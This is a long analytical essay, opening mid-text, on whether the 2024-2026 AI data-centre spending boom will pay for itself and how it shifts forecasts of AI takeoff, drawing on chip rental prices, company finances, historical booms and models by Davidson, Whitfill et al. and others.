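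This comparison is rough. Some of the rent goes to Oracle and the neoclouds, and some pays for equipment that arrived in 2026. But most of the hyperscalers' AI chips probably serve other customers and the companies' own products, which also bring in money. The remaining $33 billion to $100 billion a year looks achievable, but nobody outside the companies can check, because their accounts seldom separate AI revenue from the rest. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double it in two years.

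The source of the rent is less reassuring than its size. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) cites a Financial Times estimate that OpenAI's quarterly operating loss was $13.5 billion. If that figure is for the third quarter, OpenAI's customers covered about 43% of its costs, and investors betting on future customers covered the rest. Some of the rent that cloud companies earn from OpenAI therefore comes from those investors. By the same measure, Anthropic's customers covered about 97% of its costs.

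OpenAI's prospects have also worsened. It expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had previously forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its annualized sales were about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before, and its quarter was nearly 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

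Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term compute (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This is a cost problem for Anthropic but good news for chip owners, because a customer was willing to give up its profit to get more capacity quickly.

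Falling prices could still keep revenue down while use grows quickly. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that customers bought 79% more tokens that month but paid 39% less for each, so their spending rose only about 8%, after a 40% rise in October. One month is weak evidence, and growth of 8% a month would still multiply spending by 2.5 in a year, but the November figures show how much of the benefit can go to customers.

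### What older chips rent for

Hyperscalers don't publish how busy their AI chips are, so outsiders have to rely on rents. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour in early September 2026 on Ornn, a platform for trading computing time, up from $2.69 a month before, according to 정. If new chips had made old ones worthless within three years, that rent should have collapsed by then. Companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips were turning to the H100, which still rented for about half as much as the far more powerful B200.

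星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reports that the rent for an H100 rose almost 60% in the year to late November. It also cites analysts who think tighter credit may explain some of the rise. A company that cannot borrow to buy new chips may rent old ones.

The level of H100 rents is less certain than their direction. In mid-October the typical advertised price was $3.53 an hour, but an index of actual deals stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Dean put the cost of an H100-equivalent at $40,000 in 2024, excluding the building. At $2.74 an hour, a chip that customers use 80% of the time brings in about $19,200 a year. If 40% of that covers running costs and space, the owner keeps about $11,500 a year and recovers the $40,000, with a 10% annual return, in about four and a half years. At $3.28 an hour, it takes a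 little over three and a half years. Rents were more than a third lower in late 2025, so an owner who bought in 2024 will need longer than either estimate.

These chips can therefore pay for themselves, but only if they keep earning well past three years, the useful life that the most pessimistic critics assume. The H100's rent was rising when it passed that age, but this was during a shortage, and rents can fall quickly when supply catches up.

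Signs of overspending appeared at the end of November 2026. Rental prices on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), citing The Information. One chief executive obtained three- to five-year leases at 20% below the average October price. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, though Elon Musk said prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising. Michael Burry said the fall was only beginning.

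The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" that is testing the belief that demand has no limit. Part of the cause was an American export order that left chips intended for other countries unsold in the United States. Higher financing costs and delays in building data centres also reduced demand.

Short-term prices were mixed. Ornn's hourly rate for the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that on another index, the B200 rose 4.7% in the week to 28 November, while the newer B300 fell 5.7% and the older H100 and H200 rose. Hourly prices reflect the current shortage, while multi-year contract prices reflect what both sides expect later. When contract prices fall much further than hourly rates, renters probably expect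 the shortage to ease. Long-term prices matter more for payback, because owners have to recover their costs over years. Still, SpaceX's reduced price was well above the $6.75 an hour that Ornn recorded for a B200 in September, so the fall may have undone only part of an autumn spike.

### Cash flow, debt and circular financing

According to Fitzgerald, the four largest hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left after capex, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026 from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Alphabet's was −$9.1 billion, partly because it paid a European fine and bought parts for chip systems it plans to sell.

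Falling free cash flow doesn't show that the spending was a mistake. Suppose a company buys $100 million of equipment that brings in $30 million a year for the following five years, a return of about 15% a year. If it doubles its purchases every year, it spends $100 million, $200 million and $400 million in the first three years and takes in nothing, $30 million and $90 million. Its free cash flow is −$100 million, then −$170 million, then −$310 million, even though every purchase earns that 15%. The cash comes back once the purchases stop growing so fast.

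Negative free cash flow does mean that the builders depend on lenders. Wachter and Wachter warn that the five companies "risk bankruptcy" unless profits grow in line with the spending. This looks too strong for the four largest in 2025, because they still had cash left over after paying for much higher capex that year. The warning is more plausible for smaller companies. In early November the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, reached a record, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

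The European Central Bank (ECB) is more worried about the AI commitments that don't appear on balance sheets, which it puts at more than $4 trillion, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and that circular financing makes real demand hard to gauge. But the bank accepts that the hyperscalers' earnings have so far broadly kept pace with expectations, according to Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*. Nvidia, which has invested in its customers and backed their data-centre loans, now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support.

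Circular financing inflates suppliers' sales, so the payback test should count money from customers who have no stake in the suppliers. Anthropic's token sales mostly pass this test, although some of its customers are start-ups that depend on venture capital. OpenAI's spending passes it less well, because investors cover more than half of the company's costs.

Anthropic is now raising money from the public too. Its prospectus of 17 November, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), offered 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each. That would raise $56 billion to $63 billion, enough for about a year and a half of compute at the third quarter's rate of spending.

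### Tests for a bubble

Whether a data centre earns back its cost is a separate question from whether investors overpaid for a company's shares. Economists usually reserve the word "bubble" for the shares. A price contains a bubble if it is higher than the asset's future payouts can justify and people buy mainly because they expect to resell for more.

Wang and Chen compare the main ways to detect one and propose using them together.

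| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Residual exuberance | Compares the market price with a value estimated from future cash flows | Small changes in the assumed profit margin or market share change the value greatly |
| Explosive-root tests (SADF and GSADF) | Look for periods when a price grows faster the higher it gets | Cannot tell a bubble from a business whose profits are exploding |
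| Log-periodic power law (LPPL) | Fits a curve that rises ever faster, with quickening swings, towards a likely breaking point | The fit is unstable and raises false alarms |
| Hype and share issues | Track news coverage, mentions of AI on earnings calls, and new funding | Attention can reflect real news |
| Capex payback | Applies the revenue condition to data centres | Depends on guesses about chip life and use |

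Wang and Chen designed these tests for AI companies but did not run them, so the paper has no test results. They based their overall verdict, that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics", on other people's evidence. They expect the bubbles to be in highly valued private laboratories, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. They think the leading chip suppliers and other profitable infrastructure companies have much better support, because their revenue already exists.

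Wang and Chen's breakdown by type of company is more useful than a single verdict on the whole industry, but events have already complicated it. They would have rated Nvidia among the best-supported companies, yet its shares fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November 2026, while the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 17.9% (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Nvidia's sales were still growing quickly, with its latest quarterly revenue at $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier.

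Croucher gives other reasons for the fall, including interest rates near 5% on American government debt and a scandal that briefly removed Nvidia's chief executive. Investors also feared that the results of the American midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. According to Reuters, UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity the United States is expected to add in 2028. A political limit on building would hurt Nvidia's future sales but help owners of existing data centres, who would face less competition. The sell-off is therefore weak evidence of whether the capacity of 2024 and 2025 will pay for itself.

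An explosive-root test would work poorly here for a similar reason. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, so an explosive rise in its share price could have reflected that growth. Wang and Chen also cite research on earlier booms which found that sharp rises in an industry's shares made a crash more likely but did not lower the average return for investors who bought during the boom.

### Railways and telecoms

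The closest historical comparisons are the British railway boom of the 1840s and the American telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Both financially ruined many of their investors but left behind networks that people used for decades.

| | British railways | American telecoms | AI infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak spending as a share of GDP | about 7% (1847) | about 1.5% | about 2.5% in late 2026, including ordinary computers |
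| Life of the assets | Over a century for tunnels and embankments | Decades for buried fibre | Three to six years for chips, 7 to 40 for data centres |
| Investors' losses | Shares fell by about two thirds from 1845 to 1850 | Many bankruptcies, including WorldCom in 2002 | Nvidia's shares fell by almost half in six weeks |
| What remained | Much of the country's main network | Cables that later internet traffic filled | Unknown |

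The railway figure for GDP comes from Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies the history of investment booms. As a share of GDP, AI spending has passed the telecoms peak but is still far below the railway peak, although the sums are much larger because the American economy is much larger now.

Telecoms builders made two mistakes that bear on AI. WorldCom executives claimed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Engineers also found ways to send many more signals down each strand of glass, so the cables could carry far more than their builders had planned. Demand grew quickly, but capacity grew much faster, and prices collapsed. A study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, which Croucher cites, traced the surge in spending and the many bankruptcies that followed. Demand eventually caught up, but too late to save many of the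 builders.

Better algorithms could get more work out of the AI chips that companies already own, as better lasers did with fibre. If this happens, token prices should fall sharply, as they did in November. So far, customers have responded to cheaper AI by using much more of it, and their total spending has continued to grow.

AI chips also lose their value faster than cables. A company that laid too much fibre in 1999 could still sell it in 2009. A chip that sits idle from 2026 to 2030 will have lost most of its value, because newer chips will do the same work with much less electricity. An AI bust would therefore leave less behind than the telecoms bust did. The buildings, power connections and cooling systems would last, but on Van Nieuwerburgh's figures they make up only about a third of a data centre's cost.

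The short life of chips also limits how long a glut can last, an advantage telecoms companies did not have. At the 25% yearly rate of wear and obsolescence that Wachter and Wachter assume, half of any surplus disappears in about two and a half years if nobody adds to it.

### Losing money and building too early

Investors can lose money on capacity that was useful and well timed. If a neocloud goes bankrupt, its creditors sell its chips to a buyer who can run them profitably at a much lower rent. The lenders lose money, but the chips keep running, probably for less. For example, an H100 that rents for $2.74 an hour and costs 40% of that to run is worth keeping on at any rent above about $1.10.

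The claim that the spending came too early for AI progress is harder to support. It would mean that companies could have waited and achieved as much, or that they had no good use for the chips when they arrived. The first is partly true. Computing power per dollar roughly doubled during 2025 as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the previous generation, so a buyer who waited a year could have bought up to twice as much. But buyers who waited faced higher memory prices and rents in 2026, and competed with other customers for existing chips, including old ones. Being short of capacity cost Anthropic $5 billion in short-term compute.

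The chips were also in use. OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, and the best agents' success rate on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41% in the year after October 2025. Nobody knows how much of that progress depended on the extra chips, because algorithms improved at the same time. But some capacity has clearly been built ahead of revenue. Meta told investors in October 2026 that its AI model Muse takes a lot of compute to run and would become profitable only after its revenue grew and its running costs fell. Meta expects those costs to fall more than tenfold within a year.

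The productivity gains needed to justify today's AI revenue are too small to see in national statistics. The two laboratories' sales of about $108 billion a year are about 0.1% of world output, so customers could be getting twice the value they pay for and productivity figures would barely move. Furman's judgement that the productivity gains from AI are "debatable and not large" therefore gives little support to the sceptics' argument that businesses have little reason to keep paying for it.

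The 2026 guidance implies roughly $550 billion of AI spending, which would bring the three-year total to about $900 billion. If chips last four years and the required return is 10%, that capacity needs to earn about $370 billion a year, or a third of a percent of world output. The AI laboratories' sales would have to more than triple just to match that amount, without covering their own staff and research. That could happen within two years if their revenue keeps growing as fast as it did in 2026, but OpenAI's sales were flat in the autumn.

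Davidson's trigger helps show whether $370 billion is realistic. To earn that much, the owners of the chips would need to collect about an eighth of the $3 trillion a year that people earn for 6% of cognitive tasks. If AI has already passed the trigger, as seems likely, the main obstacles are slow adoption and price competition. Either could leave investors with losses even though the boom rested on a correct expectation that AI would soon be able to do a meaningful share of paid work.

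## What does each reading imply for takeoff dates?

The boom's extra spending probably brings the end of a takeoff forward by less than two years, even if developers make the best use of the new chips. Faster progress in algorithms has moved takeoff dates by about a decade, and AI that helps with AI research may now be moving them again. The readings differ over when a takeoff would start, how long it would last, and how much a fall in spending would delay it.

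### Davidson's dates and the rule behind them

Davidson's median date for full automation, when AI could readily do every cognitive task, is 2043, and his median takeoff lasts about three years. He got both figures by running the Full Takeoff Model 10,000 times, drawing new values for the uncertain inputs each time. Takeoff length depended most on the effective compute needed to train AI that can do everything. His main runs used a median requirement of about 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, and he repeated them with a median of about 10³¹.

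| Chance that it happens by this date, or takes no longer than this | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation, main runs | 2029 | 2032 | 2043 | 2070 |
| Length of takeoff, main runs (years) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| Full automation, lower compute needs | 2027 | 2028 | 2033 | 2044 |
| Length of takeoff, lower compute needs (years) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

Early dates and short takeoffs tend to come together, although no column describes a single simulated future. If full automation needs little compute, the step up from partial automation must be small. Developers would also reach partial automation while their largest training run still used a small share of the world's chips, so they could move quickly to full automation by using more of them. Davidson then adjusted the results by eye for delays and sudden jumps that the simulation leaves out. He kept the median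 of three years but widened the range, with a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than about four months and a 10% chance of one longer than 20 years.

Underneath the simulation is a simple rule:

length of takeoff = distance ÷ speed

The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20%. Davidson's best guess is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or 10,000 times as much, with a plausible range of 1 to 8. His evidence supports different estimates. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size would cover the distance, or about 5 OOMs. Human brain data suggest a smaller number. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points, so a tenfold larger one would, by a very speculative extrapolation, add over 100. If a tenfold larger model needs 100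 times the training compute, the distance is only 2 OOMs.

The speed is the growth rate of the largest training run's effective compute. After a wake-up, he expected it to grow by about 0.7 OOMs a year while developers took a larger share of the world's chips, and by about 0.4 once they could take no more. At these rates, a 4-OOM gap takes about eight years to cross.

### Spending the headroom early

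The effect of a spending boom on these dates depends on whether it uses up the headroom, which is how much a developer can grow by taking a larger share of existing chips. Suppose, for example, that the gap is 4 OOMs, steady growth is 0.4 OOMs a year, and a developer has 1 OOM of headroom that it can use all at once. Suppose also that steady growth alone would reach the 20% mark in ten years.

| What happens | Takeoff starts | Takeoff lasts | Full automation |
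|---|---|---|---|
| Developers use the headroom when takeoff starts | Year 10 | 7.5 years | Year 17.5 |
| Developers use the headroom beforehand | Year 7.5 | 10 years | Year 17.5 |
| Total spending doubles, headroom used when takeoff starts | Year 9.25 | 7.5 years | Year 16.75 |
| AI helps with research, headroom used when takeoff starts | Year 10 | 3 years | Year 13 |
| AI helps with research, headroom used beforehand | Year 7.5 | 4 years | Year 11.5 |

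In the first two rows, the world has to cover 8 OOMs between today and full automation. One comes from headroom and seven come from steady growth, which takes 17.5 years whether the headroom is used early or late. Using it early starts takeoff 2.5 years sooner but also makes takeoff 2.5 years longer, so the end date stays the same.

Doubling total spending adds compute that would not otherwise exist. If the budget for the largest run doubles along with the total, that run gains 0.3 OOMs of compute, equal to 0.75 years of steady growth, and every later date moves earlier by the same amount.

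The last two rows add AI's contribution to AI research. In the *Takeoff speeds report*'s best-guess simulations, takeoff lasts 5 years with AI's help and 14 years without it. Across all the cases, Davidson estimates that the help makes the crossing about 2.5 times as fast. In the example, this raises growth from 0.4 to 1 OOM a year as soon as takeoff starts. In these rows, an early start does bring the end forward, by 1.5 years. AI begins to help 2.5 years sooner, but the developers need one extra year to cover the OOM that headroom would have supplied.

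AI's help grows gradually in the simulation, so the example exaggerates how suddenly things change at the 20% mark. The example also shows that extra spending saves less time as AI's help grows. An extra doubling of spending saves nine months at 0.4 OOMs a year but less than four months at 1 OOM a year.

Headroom also matters for safety. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson notes that scaling up training runs before AI is very capable would leave no headroom for a sudden leap once it is. But he adds that doing so early might cause a wake-up, and so leave less time for safety research and other preparations.

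### If the boom was an early wake-up

In Davidson's framework, an early wake-up means an earlier start and less headroom later. But the boom of 2024 and 2025 will probably leave more headroom than he forecast, because most of the new chips went to other uses. Headroom in 2030 will probably be about 2 to 3 orders of magnitude, compared with his forecast of 1 to 2.

That leaves the start of takeoff roughly where it was and makes a shorter takeoff possible. Davidson guessed that engineers could raise the largest run's share of the world's chips by about 1 OOM every two years. With steady growth of 0.4 OOMs a year, the total is 0.9 OOMs a year, so crossing a 4-OOM gap would take about 4.4 years and raise the share by 2.2 OOMs. If the share can rise by only 1 OOM, the same gap takes 7.5 years. Both figures leave out any speedup from AI.

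The end date also moves earlier, because more chips exist. Buyers increased the computing power they bought about 2.5-fold a year, while he had expected about 1.5-fold. Over the three years from 2024 to 2026, the difference compounds to a factor of 4.6, or about 0.7 OOMs. At 0.4 OOMs a year, that brings the date forward by about 1.7 years. This is an upper estimate, since his forecast covered all graphics chips and some of the new AI chips took factory space from other kinds. It also depends on a developer eventually concentrating the chips on a very large run instead of using them to serve customers.

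An early wake-up could also speed up AI progress in other ways. Labs' fast-growing compute budgets pay for experiments that lead to better algorithms. Davidson's simulation includes spending on software research but treats it mainly as spending on people, so it would miss much of this effect.

### If the boom was growth on trend

If spending only followed its earlier trend, there is no reason to change the takeoff dates, and the surge that Davidson predicted is still to come. Hyperscaler capex fits this reading through 2025. The guidance for 2026 is about 60% above the old trend, or 0.7 of a doubling. If the budget for the largest training run rose in proportion, the dates would come forward by about half a year, and by less after allowing for higher memory prices.

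The surge could be large. *Takeoff speeds report* lets the world's spending on compute rise until it reaches 10% of world output, and AI investment in 2026 is about 1%. The remaining tenfold increase would equal 2.5 years of steady growth, though factories, power supplies and grid connections would limit how quickly it could happen. If the simulation is right, the surge should show up soon, because AI probably passed the 6% trigger during 2026. Part of this year's rise above the trend could be a wake-up happening when the simulation predicts. A clearer sign would be the cost of the largest run growing much faster than its recent 2.4-fold a year.

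The dates do need changing, for a reason unrelated to the boom. Effective compute has been growing about 10.7-fold a year, or slightly over 1 OOM, including a roughly threefold annual gain from better algorithms. The largest models of 2026 are about 100 times short of Davidson's 20% mark. At the current growth rate, they would reach it in about two years and cross the 4-OOM gap in about four more. Takeoff would then start in 2028 and end in 2032, even with no wake-up and no extra help from AI. Davidson's best-guess simulation, with the same compute requirements, reached full automation in 2044.

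This estimate assumes that his compute requirements are right and that growth continues. The electricity forecasts discussed earlier imply that AI computing power will grow only about 1.6-fold a year for the rest of the decade. If growth in the largest training run's compute slowed to that rate and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow by about 0.7 OOMs a year. Takeoff would then start in 2029 and end around 2035.

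### How well can the model date a wake-up?

Any argument that a wake-up came early, on time or not at all depends on when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. The simulation's estimate of that date is less solid than it looks. A critic who read the code found that every threshold below full automation follows from two numbers: the compute needed to automate all tasks and the size of the gap between 20% and 100% automation.

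The code splits the gap into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale and places the 5% mark two and a half steps below the 20% mark. With a 4-OOM gap, each step is a factor of 3.7, so automating 5% of tasks takes 27 times less compute than automating 20%. With a 7-OOM gap, each step is a factor of ten, and the ratio is 316.

Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, perhaps because AI would have to learn them by long trial and error, but does not change their mind about the easiest fifth. The gap widens from 4 to 7 OOMs, and the code, oddly, cuts the compute needed to automate the easiest tasks by a factor of nearly 12. The critic found that the wake-up then comes about 2.5 years sooner.

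The same problem also occurs in reverse. If a trick such as step-by-step reasoning could lift AI from 20% to 100% with almost no extra compute, the gap would shrink to nothing, and the simulated wake-up would come three years later. When the critic rewrote the code to make the early thresholds fixed fractions of the 20% mark, neither change affected the wake-up.

Davidson knew the curve was rough. The *Takeoff speeds report* explains that the program draws it mechanically from the size of the gap, with the stretch from about 1% to 20% of tasks half as wide as the stretch from 20% to 100%. His best guess was that the early stretch is about as wide as the later one, or wider. He did not use this guess because, in scenarios where full automation was fairly easy, it would have implied that the AI of 2022 could already do far more than 1% of tasks.

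In the code as written, reaching the trigger of 6% of tasks takes roughly a twentieth of the compute needed for 20%, so the largest models of mid-2026 had about a fifth of the compute required and models would reach the trigger in early 2027. If the early stretch is as wide as the later one, the trigger takes about 1/400 of the compute needed for 20%, and developers passed it in late 2025. The direct evidence suggests a date between these two, with a few per cent of tasks in 2025 and probably more than 6% by late 2026.

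An error of 2.5 years would matter a great deal in judging whether a wake-up was early, because the break in chip sales came only two or three years before AI could do 6% of tasks. In practice the error is smaller, because a 12-fold change in compute took 2.5 years at the simulation's growth rates but takes about one year at the pace Epoch AI has measured. Buyers multiplied their purchases of AI chips in 2023, before any of these dates, so the order of events holds even though the model cannot show exactly how early the purchases were.

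The critic also raised a broader objection. Davidson concluded from the simulation that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff ends earlier because AI has longer to help with research. That is true when only one input changes, but in reality the causes of a slow takeoff may also delay its end. If companies struggle to fit AI into their work, for example, AI will also do less to speed up research. For the boom, this makes an earlier start weaker evidence of an earlier end than the example with headroom suggests.

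### If the spending overshot

In an overshoot, investors would eventually spend less, and compute would grow more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown would delay AI progress, measured by METR's time horizon metric. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model can complete half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

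Their argument has three steps:

1. Time horizon depends on effective compute.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute, and new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. When compute for experiments grows at a steady rate, algorithms eventually improve at a rate proportional to it.
3. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. That can happen in their model only if each percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage.

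The growth rate of time horizon is therefore proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grows half as fast, time horizon does too.

To test the third step, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose models share the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose roughly linearly with compute over about four orders of magnitude, with a similar slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after they adjusted for larger models that had too little training data for their size. The line flattened slightly at the top, and they do not regard two families as decisive evidence. They also inferred most of the models' time horizons from other tests instead of measuring them.

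They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute keeps growing at about its old pace until 2028 and then slows. AI would first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029 on the old trend, and in 2033 with the slowdown. The slowdown would delay AI that completes them 80% of the time by seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due in early 2029 slips by one year and a milestone due in early 2032 slips by four. A slowdown starting in 2027 would add another year to each delay. OpenAI's missed revenue targets and growing losses make an early slowdown more likely than when the study came out, though Anthropic's rapidly rising spending partly offsets this.

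The study models a planned easing of growth, which is milder than a crash. In its equations, even if compute stayed flat, researchers would still run experiments on the chips they had, and algorithms would keep improving, but more and more slowly. A cut deep enough to shrink the stock of chips would slow progress more, though existing chips would soften the effect for a few years.

Delays could also be shorter than the study suggests, because the largest run uses a small share of the world's compute. If total spending stopped growing, a developer could still enlarge its biggest run for several years by taking chips from other uses. An overshoot would make this cheaper by lowering chip rental prices. The developer's budget would still be a limit, and OpenAI's depends heavily on investors. Moving compute from experiments into the final run would also slow the search for better algorithms.

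A rough lower estimate of the delay assumes that algorithms and chip prices keep improving as they have, but the budget for the largest training run stays at its 2026 level. Effective compute would then grow by about 0.65 OOMs a year instead of slightly over 1. Under Davidson's compute requirements, takeoff would start in 2029 instead of 2028 and end in about 2036 instead of 2032. The delay would be longer if algorithmic progress also slowed, as Whitfill and colleagues expect.

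Davidson's simulation cannot show any of this, because its wake-up never ends. He argued that takeoff was unlikely to last more than ten years unless full automation needed an extremely large amount of compute. The critic offered a counterexample that resembles an overshoot. AI might automate the easy tasks quickly and then stall on harder ones because good training data is lacking. Disappointed investors would cut their spending, and takeoff would last a long time even if full automation needed only a modest amount of compute.

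### Does AI research now matter more than capex?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the only thing limiting algorithmic progress. If so, extra researchers, human or AI, would add nothing without more chips, and capex would largely determine the dates. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. If one began, their forecast would no longer hold. In an appendix they add human researchers as a second input. The delay from slower compute growth then stays the same if growth in the number of researchers slows too, but shrinks if the number keeps growing, which AI that can do research could make possible.

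According to *Takeoff speeds report*, a software-only singularity requires *r* to be greater than 1, where *r* is the number of times that algorithms double in efficiency when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers, running on a fixed set of chips, take a year to double that total. If *r* is 1.25, Davidson's central estimate, algorithms become 2.4 times as efficient, and the same chips can run 2,400 researchers. The next doubling of research needs twice as much work but takes only ten months, and the one after that is quicker still. If *r* is 0.8, the chips can run only about 1,740 researchers, the next doubling takes 14 months, and progress slows down.

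The dividing line is therefore *r* = 1, and Davidson's range of 0.8 to 5 includes values on both sides of it. He thought a software-only singularity was about 65% likely and would probably improve algorithms by 2 to 3 orders of magnitude before returns ran out. His main doubt was that researchers may run short of compute for experiments, and Whitfill and colleagues build their model on this point.

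The AI Futures Model, published by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, includes both inputs. Its central milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a laboratory's coding. The modellers estimate how much effective compute this milestone requires by extending the trend in time horizons. They then fit a curve for the share of coding that AI automates, which reaches 100% at the milestone and is matched earlier on to how much AI speeds up programmers today. Automated coding and compute for experiments together determine how fast algorithms improve.

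The weak point is how far the trend must be extrapolated. One estimate is that an Automated Coder needs a time horizon of about 130 years of human work. That is between ten and eleven doublings beyond a month-long task, or about six more years at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. The modellers acknowledge that their model would be more accurate if it represented how programmers delegate work to AI agents and review it. They also assume how a laboratory splits its compute between experiments, training and customers, although a company would adjust the split as AI became more useful.

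*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project that shows how the two inputs combine. In this scenario, AI goes from Automated Coder to outperforming top experts in 18 months. A laboratory's compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. By the end, better AI also makes research ten times as fast for the same compute.

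Over the 18 months, compute grows eightfold, which speeds up research 2.8-fold, while AI's own improvement speeds it up tenfold. The two still affect the length of the period about equally, because AI's contribution comes late. The 18 months would become about 32 if compute stopped growing at the start, and about 30 if AI's help stopped improving instead. The second figure assumes that AI's help normally rises by the same percentage with each step in capability.

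A mere slowdown would matter much less. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, the takeoff would last between 22 and 23 months. An overshoot that would cause years of delay if it came before the Automated Coder would cause only a few months of delay if it came after. Gan's figures are scenario assumptions, not estimates, and the stages differ from Davidson's 20% and 100% marks. They still show why the timing of an investment slump matters as much as its size.

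The most direct evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot check this closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

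Growth in spending does not explain the change, because Anthropic's compute spending grew about fourfold a year both before and after October 2025. Under the rule that Whitfill and colleagues derived, steady growth in compute should produce steady progress. If METR is right, Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that compute is the only bottleneck no longer holds for Anthropic.

AI's help still does not account for most of Anthropic's progress. If it supplied between half and all of the increase when the pace doubled, it accounts for between a quarter and a half of the current pace, plus whatever it contributed before October 2025. The rest is the pace the company already had from more compute, more staff and earlier AI tools. AI's help now explains more of the acceleration than capex does, but compute probably still matters at least as much for the overall pace.

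The two are also hard to separate, because AI agents that do research run on the chips that capex pays for. Gan notes that, in one frontier laboratory's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of compute spending was for purposes other than serving paying customers. A fall in investment would mean fewer experiments and fewer AI agents to work on them.

If effective compute everywhere grew twice as fast as the pace measured earlier in the decade, Davidson's 20% mark would come in mid-2027 and full automation in mid-2029. These dates assume that one laboratory's recent progress on well-specified tasks extends to all cognitive work. Much of that work is not well specified, like the staff tasks that AI could not finish to Epoch AI's standard.
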